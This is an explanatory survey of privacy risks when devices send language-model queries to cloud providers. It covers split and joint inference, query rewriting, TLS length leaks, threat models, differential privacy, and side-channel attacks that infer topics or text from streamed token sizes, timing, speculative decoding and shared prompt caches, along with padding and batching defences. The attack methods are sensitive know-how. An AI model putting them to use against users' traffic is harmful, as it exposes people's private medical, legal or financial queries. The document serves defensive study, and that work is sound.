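# Privacy when a device hands language-model queries to the cloud: what network observers, providers and intermediaries can learn

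## How a query leaves the device and who can see it

Many AI assistants on phones and laptops combine a small language model that runs on the device with a much larger one that runs in another company's data centre. The assistant answers some queries with the small model and delegates others, sending the query, or part of the work of answering it, to the large model. Delegation raises a privacy problem because what the user typed, or something computed from it, leaves the device. The company that runs the large model (the provider) may learn things from this data, and so may anyone who watches the network or operates a service in between.

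Devices delegate queries to the cloud because models small enough to run locally are still much weaker. In *Empowering Edge Agents*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, on 128 office-style tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, which is roughly small enough for a device, had an average completion score of 39 out of 100 on its own, while GLM-5.3 in the cloud scored 83. But the cloud-only runs exposed 87% of the sensitive items that the researchers had marked in the task files. Four ways of sharing the work between the two models gave intermediate results, with completion scores from 44 to 60 and exposure from 13% to 45%. The way a device delegates can matter a lot for privacy even when the quality of the work is almost the same. Two of the four methods had completion scores of about 53, but one exposed 28% of the sensitive items and the other 16%.

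### One query, four arrangements

Suppose a user types, "Dr Okafor at Northgate Clinic put me on citalopram. Can I take tramadol with it?" Citalopram is an antidepressant, tramadol is an opioid painkiller, and the two can interact dangerously. A useful answer depends on both drugs but not on the doctor or the clinic, which mostly help an outsider work out who is asking.

The simplest arrangement is to send the whole query. The device encrypts it, and the provider decrypts it, runs the large model and sends back the answer. The provider then has the doctor's name, the clinic, both drugs and the answer, and can usually link them to an account and a network address.

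Alternatively, the device can rewrite the query before sending it. *PAPILLON* (2024) proposed this as "privacy-conscious delegation", in which a trusted local model queries the remote one on the user's behalf. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) describes how the local model reads the request, writes a less revealing version, sends only that version, and combines the remote answer with the original request. In the example, it might send "Is it safe to take tramadol with citalopram?" and add the clinic back when it suggests whom to call.

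Huang, Cao and Yang judge each detail by whether the remote model needs it for the task. A peanut allergy, for example, is relevant to a request for hiking snacks but not to one for a Python script. Filters that delete by category can't make that distinction, and one that deleted every medical term would make the Okafor query unanswerable. Even after a perfect rewrite, the provider learns that this account asked about citalopram and tramadol, because removing that information would remove the question.

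The other two arrangements divide the model's computation, which works as follows. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("citalopram" might become three). It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer produces new lists, called activations, for the next layer. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, generating the answer one token at a time.

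In split inference, the first few layers run on the device and the rest run in the cloud. In the protocol described in *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the device computes the embeddings, applies its layers and uploads the resulting activations. The server applies the remaining layers and chooses the next token. It receives nothing about the query except the activations, which don't look like text, but an inversion attack can often recover the text from them.

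A more basic leak in this arrangement is that the server generates the answer and can therefore read it. A reply that begins "Tramadol and citalopram both raise serotonin" reveals most of what was sensitive in the question. Moving the final choice of token to the device does not necessarily prevent this. In the design described in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the device picks each token but then sends it to the cloud so that the large model can check it and continue.

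The last arrangement has a small and a large model answer jointly. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, study a version in which the large model receives only a public part of the input, while the small model on the device also has the private part. The example happens to divide neatly. "Can I take tramadol with it?" could go to the cloud, and the sentence about Dr Okafor and citalopram could stay on the device. At each step both models produce probabilities for the next token, and the system mixes them:

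p_mixed = α · p_large + (1 − α) · p_small

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, and the large model gives "serotonin" a probability of 0.1 while the small model gives it 0.6, the mixture gives it 0.35.

The provider sees different information depending on where the mixing happens. If it happens in the cloud, the device has to upload the small model's probabilities, which are computed with the private sentence in the input. If it happens on the device, the provider sees only the chosen tokens, which the large model needs in order to continue. Zhang and colleagues found that either signal lets the provider recover part of the private text. The arrangement also assumes that the input has already been sorted into public and private parts. Their test data came sorted, with the question in one part and a supporting passage in the other, but most real queries don't.

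### What encryption covers

In all four arrangements, the data normally crosses the network under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS lets the device check that it is talking to the right server, keeps outsiders from reading the data and makes any alteration detectable. It does not hide how much data there is, as Rescorla (2026) states in the introduction to the current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*.

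TLS cuts data into records of at most 16,384 bytes of content and encrypts each one separately. Every record has an unencrypted header that gives the length of the encrypted part. That length includes the content, any padding, one byte for the content type, and a fixed number of bytes that the cipher adds, which is 16 for the common AES-GCM cipher. So with AES-GCM and no padding, the encrypted part is always 17 bytes longer than the content, and the 80-character example query would give an encrypted length of 97. A real request is longer because the app wraps the query in formatting and often adds the earlier conversation, but the arithmetic is the same. The standard lets senders decide when to add padding and how much.

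Streaming makes the lengths more informative. Most assistants show an answer as the model produces it, so the server sends each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as it exists. If each record held one token and nothing else, "tramadol" would show up as 25 bytes and "it" as 19. Someone watching the connection would see the length of each token and the pauses between tokens, and could use these for traffic analysis, which infers content or activity from the size, timing and direction of packets.

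In split inference, anyone who can see the size of the upload can also count the tokens in the query, unless the upload is padded. If the model uses 4,096 numbers per token, at two bytes each, every token adds about 8 kilobytes. For a 20-token query, the device uploads 81,920 numbers, or about 164 kilobytes, in place of some 80 bytes of text.

### Services between the device and the provider

TLS protects a connection between two endpoints, and the second endpoint is sometimes an intermediary rather than the provider. Many programs, especially coding assistants, reach models through a router, a service that forwards requests to several providers from a single address. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the user's TLS session ends at the router, which opens a second session to the provider. The router can therefore read both the prompt and the answer,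 and the user's software can't tell whether the answer it gets is the one the provider sent.

Routers are common. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of New API, a popular open-source router template, though the number of routers in operation is probably much smaller.

A translation agent, the component that rewrites or masks a query, can run on the device or as a service operated by another company. On the device, it performs the rewriting step of the second arrangement. If another company runs it, that company receives the query as the user typed it, including Dr Okafor's name, and the provider receives only the cleaned version.

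The device has access to everything in every arrangement. The table shows what the other parties can see when the sender adds no padding and any rewriting happens on the device.

| Arrangement | Someone recording the encrypted traffic | The provider, and any router on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Query sent whole | Server address, sizes, timing | Full query and answer |
| Query rewritten on the device | Server address, sizes, timing | Rewritten query and its answer |
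| Split inference | The same, with upload size proportional to the number of tokens | Activations for the query; the answer in readable form |
| Small and large model jointly | The same, with a round trip for each token of the answer | Public part of the query; the small model's probabilities or the chosen tokens |

### Three adversaries

A defence that works against one of these parties can be useless against another, so it helps to specify what each party can see and change, and what it wants.

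A network observer, such as an internet provider or whoever runs a hotel's Wi-Fi, can record encrypted packets but cannot decrypt them. It sees their addresses, sizes, directions and times, and does not alter them. An attacker who did would break the connection, since TLS detects changes. The observer wants to know what the user is asking about, or just whether the device sent a particular query to the cloud (the delegation bit).

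The semi-honest provider, also called honest-but-curious, runs the model as agreed but studies whatever it receives. Here that means linking an antidepressant and an opioid to a particular person. This is the standard assumption in research on split and joint inference. In Fan and colleagues' version, the server may analyse the activations freely but may not alter the tokens it returns. Semi-honest parties may also collude, and *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) explicitly allows for a nearby server and a cloud server combining their observations. TLS does not protect against the provider, because the provider decrypts the traffic. Li and colleagues note that in their own system, encryption in transit stops eavesdroppers, but the cloud still receives every number it needs for its share of the computation.

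A malicious intermediary can alter queries and responses as well as read them. *VeriRouter* (2026) assumes a router that may misbehave when it selects a model, rewrites the request or relays the response. The motives it lists are mostly commercial. The router could charge for an expensive model while using a cheap one, favour an affiliated company's models or insert sponsored content. Other malicious intermediaries may want the passwords and keys that pass through them. For the person asking about tramadol, the worst outcome is probably a changed answer, which is not a privacy problem.

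Papers in this field tend to treat one party as untrusted and the rest as trusted. Fan and colleagues assume a curious server and no intermediary, while Xie and colleagues assume a malicious router and an honest provider. Each assumption is reasonable for the problem studied, but a user who goes through a router to a curious provider can't rely on either result alone.

### The threat model in AVEC

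*AVEC* (Gaikwad, 2025) is unusual in naming all three kinds of adversary, which it calls "external observers" on the network, "semi-honest service providers" and "malicious translation agents". Its proposed design, Adaptive Verifiable Edge Control, has three components. A local agent on the device decides whether to delegate a query and how much privacy to give up for it. A translation agent replaces names and similar details at random, and attaches a record of its settings for the device to check. A remote agent, an ordinary large model, answers the masked query.

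Gaikwad assumes that the device is trustworthy and free of malware, and that encryption protects the messages between components. The remote model's operator may pry but returns correct answers. The translation agent may cheat on the masking, but it must still produce a record that the device can check. The threat model excludes attacks on the device, side channels (leaks through incidental signals such as timing), denial of service against the translation agent, and whatever the remote model memorised in training.

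Most of what a network observer can use is a side channel, the size and timing of packets. AVEC randomises the text and any announced delegation bit, but it has no padding to disguise the packets themselves. It is also unclear where the translation agent runs. Gaikwad writes that raw queries never leave the device, which implies that the agent runs there, but also worries about the load on translation agents that serve millions of users, which suggests a server. If the agent runs on someone else's server, the operator can read the full Okafor query, however well the agent masks it afterwards.

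AVEC is, as Gaikwad says, a conceptual paper, and its evaluation is a simulation with no live language model. In each of 30 trials, 100 simulated users sent ten queries apiece. The simulation used simple rules to estimate how sensitive a query was and whether the device could answer it. In the high-privacy setting, the simulated devices delegated about two thirds of their queries. The paper reports very small p-values for the differences from simpler policies, but Gaikwad chose the ranges that the costs and delays came from, so those tests describe the simulator. The paper's definitions and proofs are more useful and don't depend on the simulation.

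### Differential privacy and randomised response

AVEC's guarantees take the form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any output can depend on one protected item. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two inputs that differ only in that item. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

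The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0, the two inputs produce each output with the same probability, so an observer learns nothing about the item. Larger values allow an observer to learn more. Gaikwad also uses a looser version that adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

What the guarantee protects depends on what counts as one item. If an item is a single name, D could be the example query and D′ the same query with "Dr Mensah" in place of "Dr Okafor". The guarantee then limits what the provider can infer about the name, but not about the drugs. Gaikwad notes that one can instead protect everything a user contributes, which is a much stronger requirement.

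The simplest procedure that meets the definition is binary randomised response, which reports the true value of a two-valued fact with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and the opposite value otherwise. Suppose a device uses it to report its delegation bit, with ε = ln 3, about 1.1. The device reports "delegated" with probability 0.75 if it did delegate and 0.25 if it did not, a ratio of 3, which is e^ε. After seeing that report, an observer who started at even odds should be 75% sure that the device delegated, and one who started at 10% should move only to 25%. Gaikwad bounds an observer's advantage by tanh(ε/2), which here is 0.5, the difference between 0.75 and 0.25.

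Protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 0.1, the device would give the true answer 52.5% of the time, close to a coin toss. At ε = 4, it would give a false answer only 1.8% of the time. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of techniques for private requests, uses the same formula for the chance of replacing a word. Its default ε is 4, which leaves about 98% of eligible words unchanged.

Repeated reports also use up the privacy budget. If the device independently reports the same decision twice, each time at ε = ln 3, the budgets add up and the permitted ratio rises from 3 to 9. An observer who started at even odds and receives "delegated" both times should be 90% sure that the device delegated the query.

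## What encrypted traffic reveals to someone watching the network

A network observer can learn much more from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets than that the device sent a query to the cloud. Since 2024, researchers have used this information to guess the topic of a conversation, reconstruct parts of the text, and work out which model or assistant a person is using. Most of these attacks analyze the answer's traffic, because the device usually sends the query in one piece while the answer comes back in hundreds.

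How well the attacks work depends on how the service groups tokens into packets and how much the observer already knows about what the user might ask. Published success rates mostly come from tests in which the observer knows a lot.

### From a streamed answer to a list of numbers

Suppose the answer to the tramadol question begins "Both drugs raise serotonin", and the model's tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) keeps these words whole. A token normally includes the space before the word, so the four tokens are 4, 6, 6 and 10 characters long. If the server sends each token in its own TLS record, with 100 bytes of fixed formatting plus the 17 bytes that TLS adds, the observer sees encrypted lengths of 121, 123, 123 and 127 bytes. Subtracting 117 from each gives the token lengths. The observer can find that constant by using the same service as an ordinary customer and measuring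 the record lengths in its own traffic.

Some services have repeated the whole answer so far in every message. The sizes would then be 121, 127, 133 and 143 bytes, and the observer would subtract each size from the next.

Packets that hold several tokens reveal less. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two services from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The web chatbot sent one token per packet, in short bursts. The API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, put one to three tokens in each packet. An observer could still count the tokens, because each one added about 264 bytes of formatting. For example, a packet with 804 bytes of content held three tokens with a total of 12 characters (804 − 3 × 264 = 12), but the observer could not tell how long each token was.

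Either way, the observer gets a list of sizes and a list of gaps between arrivals. It can try to reconstruct the text from these lists or compare them with lists from conversations whose content it knows.

### Turning lengths back into text

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, took the first route. This is difficult because many sentences fit the same lengths. In their example, a sentence missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun has about 800,000 grammatical completions.

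The researchers treated the problem as translation. They took T5, a pre-trained language model that can translate between languages, and trained it further to turn lists of token lengths into English, using data from about 570,000 dialogues with GPT-4. Their program split each list into rough sentences at the one-character tokens, which are almost always punctuation marks because even "a" normally carries a space. One model predicted the first sentence, and a second predicted each later sentence using the previous prediction as context. Each model generated several candidates for a sentence, and the program kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Assistants' responses were easier to reconstruct because they have a recognisable style and often open with stock phrases.

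Weiss and colleagues scored each reconstruction by how close its meaning was to the original, with 1 being a perfect match. They counted anything above 0.5 as a success, after asking 100 people whether sample reconstructions captured the original topic. In a test on 10,000 answers, 53% of first sentences passed. About 27% scored above 0.9, and 13% were correct to the character. For whole answers, 38% passed and only 1% were perfect.

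A threshold of 0.5 is lenient if the sensitive part is a detail. One reconstruction that passed changed a statement about alcohol and the liver into one about alcohol and sleep, and another changed foods that help concentration into foods that help with weight loss. An observer trying to learn which antidepressant someone was taking might well get the wrong drug.

The success rate for first sentences fell to 28% when the prompts covered topics outside the training data. It also varied between live services: 53% for OpenAI's marketplace of custom assistants, 38% for ChatGPT in a browser, and 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. These percentages are now out of date, because most of the affected companies changed their systems within about a month of hearing from Weiss and colleagues in February 2024.

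### Recognising one topic

An observer who only wants to know who is asking about a particular subject may not need to read the text. They can train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new ones. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) did this for 28 commercial models in *Whisper Leak*.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their sensitive subject. They had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question, such as "Is it against the law to launder money?", and sent each phrasing to every model 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, once each. They added random extra spaces to make every query unique, so the provider could not reuse stored computation. For each answer, they recorded the sizes of the TLS records and the time between them.

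They then trained three kinds of classifier: a combination of many small decision trees, a neural network that processes a sequence in order, and a small language model adapted to process sizes and gaps as if they were words. They left 20 of the 100 phrasings out of the training data and used them for the test.

A classifier of this kind gives each conversation a score, and the observer flags every conversation above some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the observer flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds in one number. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% in this test because about half the conversations were on topic.

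McDonald and Bar Or report an AUPRC above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but their results table lists only 13 at 98% or more, and 17 above 97%. The lowest scores were 71% and 78% for two Amazon Nova models, 77% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5, and 82% to 84% for three versions of Google's Gemini. Most of the useful information came from packet sizes. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave an AUPRC of essentially 100%, while the time gaps between packets alone never gave more than 64%. Grouping tokens did not always protect users, since Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Plus sent about four tokens at a time and the attack still scored 99%.

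I think these results are about one question rather than one topic. Nearly all 100 phrasings ask whether money laundering is illegal, so the answers are probably very similar, while the control questions range from rainbows to coding bootcamps.

The classifiers may have learnt the traffic pattern of one stock answer. Someone who described suspicious transfers at their own company would get a reply that looks different, and McDonald and Bar Or did not test broader questions like that.

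### Rare topics and false alarms

An internet provider that scanned its customers' traffic would find very few conversations about money laundering among a great many others, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than real finds. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. They report that for 17 models, an observer could catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. For eight of those models, precision stayed at 100% even when the observer caught half of the target conversations.

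The projection follows from a short formula. If r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000 · f)

Precision depends heavily on f, the false-alarm rate, and the test was too small to measure f well. For four models, precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what a single false alarm would produce if the test included about 2,343 control questions. McDonald and Bar Or do not state how many they kept for testing, but 2,343 is 20% of the 11,716 control questions, the same share as for the target phrasings. One false alarm would then make 10,000 · f equal to 4.27, and precision would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27), or 10.5%.

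Other numbers in the paper fit the same reconstruction. Three false alarms would give 3.8% and four would give 2.8%, and both values appear in the results. With 2,000 target recordings and 2,343 controls, random guessing would have an AUPRC of 46%, and the weakest classifiers score just over that. One reported value, 3.2%, falls between the values for three and four false alarms, so the reconstruction may not be exact.

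On this reading, "100% precision" means no false alarms among roughly 2,343 controls. A classifier with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.13% would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in a sample of that size. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about 12.8 false alarms, compared with an expected 0.2 correct detections at 20% recall. Precision would then be 0.2 / (0.2 + 12.8), or 1.5%. The data are therefore compatible with precision anywhere from about 1.5% to 100%. To show with the same confidence that precision is at least 50% at this recall, the researchers would have needed around 150,000 controls with no false alarms.

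McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projection is an extrapolation and should be read conservatively. They also collected a much larger set of 121,111 recordings for GPT-4o alone and found that AUPRC kept rising with more training data. They could have used that set to measure false alarms far better, but they report only AUPRC for it.

Even the pessimistic end of the range is useful to some observers. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic, a list on which 1.5% are on the topic contains about 150 times as many as a random sample of the same size. A police force could not treat a name on that list as evidence, but it could use the list to decide whom to watch more closely. Several flags on the same person would be more informative than a single flag, unless false alarms keep falling on the same people.

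### Recovering the whole conversation

Weiss and colleagues reconstructed answers, leaving the prompt to be inferred from them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues built NetEcho, a system that tries to recover both. They assume that the observer knows which application the victim uses and can use it too, as a coworker on the same office network might.

The observer first sends the application thousands of likely questions and stores each conversation with its traffic. After recording a victim's traffic, the observer uses a trained model to find the stored conversations with the most similar traffic. A language model then writes a new answer on the same subject, using only tokens that match the recorded lengths. A second language model guesses the prompt that would produce that answer. The observer sends these guesses to the application, keeps those whose traffic is closest to the victim's, and repeats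 the process up to three times.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested this on medical questions, which listed symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, and on legal questions about contract clauses. They used six set-ups based on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen3, with 100 victim conversations for each set-up and subject. They report an average success rate of 95%, using about $55 in fees and 150 hours of computing on their own graphics processors.

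Success here means an average similarity of at least 50% to the original conversation, which is a low bar. Before any reconstruction, the conversations NetEcho retrieved from the observer's own store already averaged 0.69 on the medical data and 0.52 on the legal data across the six reported similarity scores. A "recovered" conversation could therefore be largely somebody else's. Because the medical prompts followed a template, the retrieved prompts already scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, and the final versions scored between 0.94 and 0.96.

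The legal answers are better evidence. On DeepSeek's chatbot, where the observer could see the length of every token, character-level similarity rose from 0.42 for the retrieved answers to 0.90 for the reconstructed ones. On the GPT-4o API, where the observer could see only the total length of each group of tokens, the score reached 0.49. Guessing the topic was easier than recovering the text. A classifier choosing among ten topics was right 73% to 98% of the time across the six set-ups.

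The attack did not include the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves, because padding and batching left an observer with only a few large packets. Applications that other companies build on the same models can be more exposed. The provider may send tokens to such an application in protected groups, but the application's own server often passes them on to the user one at a time. A person who asks a small medical app about tramadol may be less protected from a network observer than a person who asks ChatGPT, even if the same model answers both.

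### Identifying the model, the task and the user

These attacks are hard to compare because each team used its own data and its own definition of success. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to fix this with a public dataset of recorded traffic. They sent each of 60 prompts to ten models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions, and added several thousand recordings of teams of AI agents. For each interaction they calculated 168 statistics, such as the average packet size, and they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

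The abstract gives higher accuracies than the detailed results do, and Pouryousef and colleagues do not explain the difference.

| What the classifier guesses | Number of options | Random guessing | Accuracy in the abstract | Accuracy in the detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| What kind of prompt it was | 6 | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| What task a team of agents was doing | 10 | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

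The best clue to the model was the pattern of bursts, meaning runs of packets in the same direction. Burst statistics alone identified the model 94% of the time. The classifier could separate two models built on Qwen3-14B, one of which had extra training in scientific reasoning. The smallest burst in an answer was almost always the same size for a given model, and there were eight different sizes across the ten models. That burst looks like a fixed formatting or end-of-answer message, so the classifier may partly be recognising how someone configured the server rather than the models themselves. An observer would want to identify the model mainly to pick the right classifier for the next step.

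The kind of prompt is closer to what a user might want to hide, although the benchmark's six kinds are broad: summarising, coding, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. The classifier was trained on 48 prompts and tested on 12 new ones. The length of the request alone gave 52% accuracy, mostly because a request for a summary includes the text to summarise. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore excluded the request and used only the answer's traffic, which gave the 67.4% accuracy. Coding and mathematics were the hardest to tell apart.

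The teams of agents worked on tasks including contract analysis, clinical reasoning and fixing software bugs. Traffic from one agent in the team was enough to identify the task 67% to 78% of the time, depending on how the agents coordinated. But a classifier trained on teams with one structure identified the task only 52% of the time on teams with a different structure.

All of these accuracies come from a closed set of labels. The classifier has to choose one of the listed options, and the test never includes anything else, whereas a real user might be doing any of thousands of things. Sixty prompts is also a small number, with only ten of each kind. The models had roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own server, without the crowds of other customers, the batching or the padding of a large commercial service. Small changes mattered too. When the researchers wrapped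 the prompts in extra instructions, accuracy at identifying the model fell from 93% to 70%. I

n a live network, an observer should expect to do considerably worse.

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied GPTs, the custom assistants that people build and share inside ChatGPT. Many GPTs search the web, run code or call other companies' services, and these actions leave visible patterns in the encrypted traffic. A web search produces one burst of traffic while the assistant retrieves pages and another while it summarises them. Image generation produces some text, then a wait, then a large download.

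Zhang, Deng and colleagues' system, AgentPrint, counts packets and bytes in short slices of time and passes the counts to a neural network. It identified which of 50 assistants a person was using with an F1 score of 0.866, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. The researchers also ran an open-world test, which the 2026 benchmark lacks. Some of the traffic in that test came from assistants outside the 50, and the median F1 score stayed above 0.80. The conditions were favourable to the attacker, because the researchers designed their prompts to trigger each assistant's special functions and assumed that a person uses one assistant at a time. An email-writing assistant that gets a casual health question may just produce text, and its traffic then looks much like any other chat.

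The assistants someone uses can also reveal something about them. Someone who often uses a diagnostic assistant and a medical literature search may well work in medicine. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested this by sorting occupations into 12 groups and ranking the groups by how well they matched a user's assistants. The right group was among the top three 73.9% of the time for simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and 58.9% of the time across all 923 occupations in their data. Three random picks from 12 groups would include the right one 25% of the time.

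The researchers also tested 49 real people and got 69.1%. For this test, they used the participants' preferences among assistants instead of recordings of their traffic, and simulated the mistakes an observer would make. The result supports the claim that a list of someone's assistants reveals their line of work, but nobody in the study inferred a real person's occupation from their packets.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which looks for unauthorised AI agents on company computers, notes that traffic analysis requires a recording point on the network path and a trained model for each agent and provider, and that it yields only a probability. An internet provider can set up the recording point with almost no extra effort, since the traffic already passes through its equipment. The models have to be retrained over time, because a service can change its packet format at any time and make the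 old training data useless.

### Timing leaks from faster serving

Two of the techniques providers use to make large models answer faster also make the speed depend on the text. The first is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token with its own, and the process repeats. Text therefore comes out several tokens at a time when it is predictable and one or two at a time when it is surprising. The small model might correctly predict "serotonin levels" after "Both drugs raise" but fail to predict the name of a rare side effect.

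An observer can estimate how many tokens each round of speculative decoding produced from the packet sizes or the timing. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) considers a medical chatbot that answers a known set of questions. The attacker records the traffic pattern for each question, then matches a victim's traffic against those patterns. A February 2026 post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, reprints the main results. With 50 possible prompts and little randomness in the model's answers, the attack identified the right prompt 78% to 100% of the time across four versions of speculative decoding. With more randomness, the range was 24% to nearly 100%, against 2% for random guessing. Knowing the 50 possible prompts in advance makes the attack much easier, and most users don't choose their questions from a list.

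The same post reprints the abstract of a 2024 study by Carlini and Nasr, who looked at timing more generally. On open-source systems, they could tell topics such as medical advice and coding apart with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. They also recovered phone and credit card numbers from open-source systems, but that attack required an active adversary, who does more than observe the network.

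By 2025 this leak varied a lot between providers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried to infer the topics of questions from the number of tokens in each burst, without using token lengths. On DeepSeek's chatbot, which predicts several tokens at once, they identified the correct topic from ten options for 73% of medical questions and 54% of legal ones. On the GPT-4o API the figures were 11% and 10%, no better than guessing, because nearly all of its packets held exactly two tokens. In October 2026, *Speedbumps* (2026) still described speculative decoding as a source of observable leaks, but it relied on the 2024 studies for this, and its own experiments tested attacks that slow the model down.

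The second technique is prompt caching. A model has to process every token of the prompt before it can answer, which takes time when the prompt is long. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions or the earlier part of a conversation. The provider can store the results of processing that text and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner.

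If customers share a cache, one customer can use this delay to learn about another's prompts. The attacker sends a prompt with a guessed opening and measures how long the first token takes. A fast response suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The attacker needs an account with the same provider but doesn't need to see the victim's traffic. The guess has to match from the first token, so to test for "Dr Okafor at Northgate Clinic", the attacker would also need to reproduce everything the victim's app puts before the query.

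Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, checked whether providers shared caches in this way. Using statistical tests on response times, they found caches shared across all users at seven API providers, including OpenAI. The tests showed that the conditions for a leak existed, and did not require reading anyone's prompts.

A router may send many people's requests to a provider through one account, in which case a separate cache for each account would not keep those people apart. *CacheProbe* (May 2026) audits cache isolation in these services, so researchers were still examining the question more than a year after the first audit.

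## How well padding, batching and dummy packets hide the traffic

Providers can hide some of this information by making packets larger than the text requires (padding), holding tokens back and sending several together (batching), or adding packets with no real content (injection). All three make the attacks less accurate, but versions that add little delay or data still reveal much of the information. To stop the attacks completely, a server has to send the same traffic whatever the answer is, which adds delay and uses more bandwidth.

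| Defence | What it changes | What an observer can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Size of each packet | Timing, number of packets, approximate total size |
| Batching | Number of packets, with coarser sizes and timing | Size and timing of each group, total size |
| Packet injection | Number of packets and the pattern of sizes and gaps | Traces of the real packets among the dummies |
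| Whole answer in one padded block | All detail within the answer | Start time, finishing time, rough length |
| Fixed-size packets at a fixed rate | Size, timing and number | When the transmission starts and stops |

### Why random padding only blurs the sizes

If a server adds a random 0 to 15 bytes to each token's packet, a four-letter token and a ten-letter token can produce packets of the same size, which makes the text much harder to reconstruct. But the random amounts average out over a long answer. Across 400 tokens, they add about 3,000 bytes, with a standard deviation of 92. An observer who subtracts 3,000 bytes from the total can usually estimate the length of an 1,800-character answer to within about 5% or 10%.

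Padding also doesn't change packet timing. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues simulated padding, their topic classifier performed about as well as when it used only the number of tokens in each burst. An observer could learn almost nothing from those counts on the GPT-4o API but a lot on DeepSeek's chatbot. On a server that used speculative decoding with up to six tokens per round, the counts were enough to identify the medical topic 78% of the time. The protection from the same padding can therefore vary widely between services.

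Traffic from teams of AI agents is harder to disguise, because the order and timing of their calls depend on the task. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every feature based on packet sizes or byte counts from their classifier, it still identified the team's task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Tests on commercial models

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against their money-laundering classifier, using both sizes and timing.

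| Defence | Model and host | Method | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | Live traffic with padding off and on | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | Simulation on recorded traffic | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | Simulation on recorded traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The table covers GPT-4o mini, chosen because it was both highly vulnerable and unusually resistant to the defences, so the results are close to a worst case. The before and after figures are comparable only within a row. In the main experiment, the same kind of classifier scored 91.3% on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini without padding, which is lower than its score here with padding. A different balance of on-topic and control conversations may explain part of that gap.

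A fall of about five points in a classifier's score can matter a lot when the topic is rare. Before any fixes, the best classifiers scored 98.6% on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 93.4% on Microsoft's. In the 10,000-to-one projection, an observer catching half the target conversations would have had 100% precision on the first service and 0.4% on the second. If padding has a similar effect, most of the people an observer flags would be false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or didn't repeat the projection with the defences on, so this is an inference from two unprotected services.

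When five tokens are sent as a batch, an observer sees only their total size and the sum of the time gaps between them. In the simulation, batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most models, but GPT-4o mini benefited much less, "for an unknown reason".

One possible explanation, which McDonald and Bar Or did not test, is that GPT-4o mini often opens its answers to this question with the same sentences. The first few groups of five tokens would then have similar total sizes, and the pattern would survive batching. The other results loosely fit this explanation. Decision trees, which look at sizes in fixed positions, did as well on GPT-4o mini as a neural network that reads the whole sequence. On Mistral Large, the trees scored 96% and the network nearly 100%. Timing alone was also more useful on GPT-4o mini, with a best score of 77% against 64% for Mistral Large.

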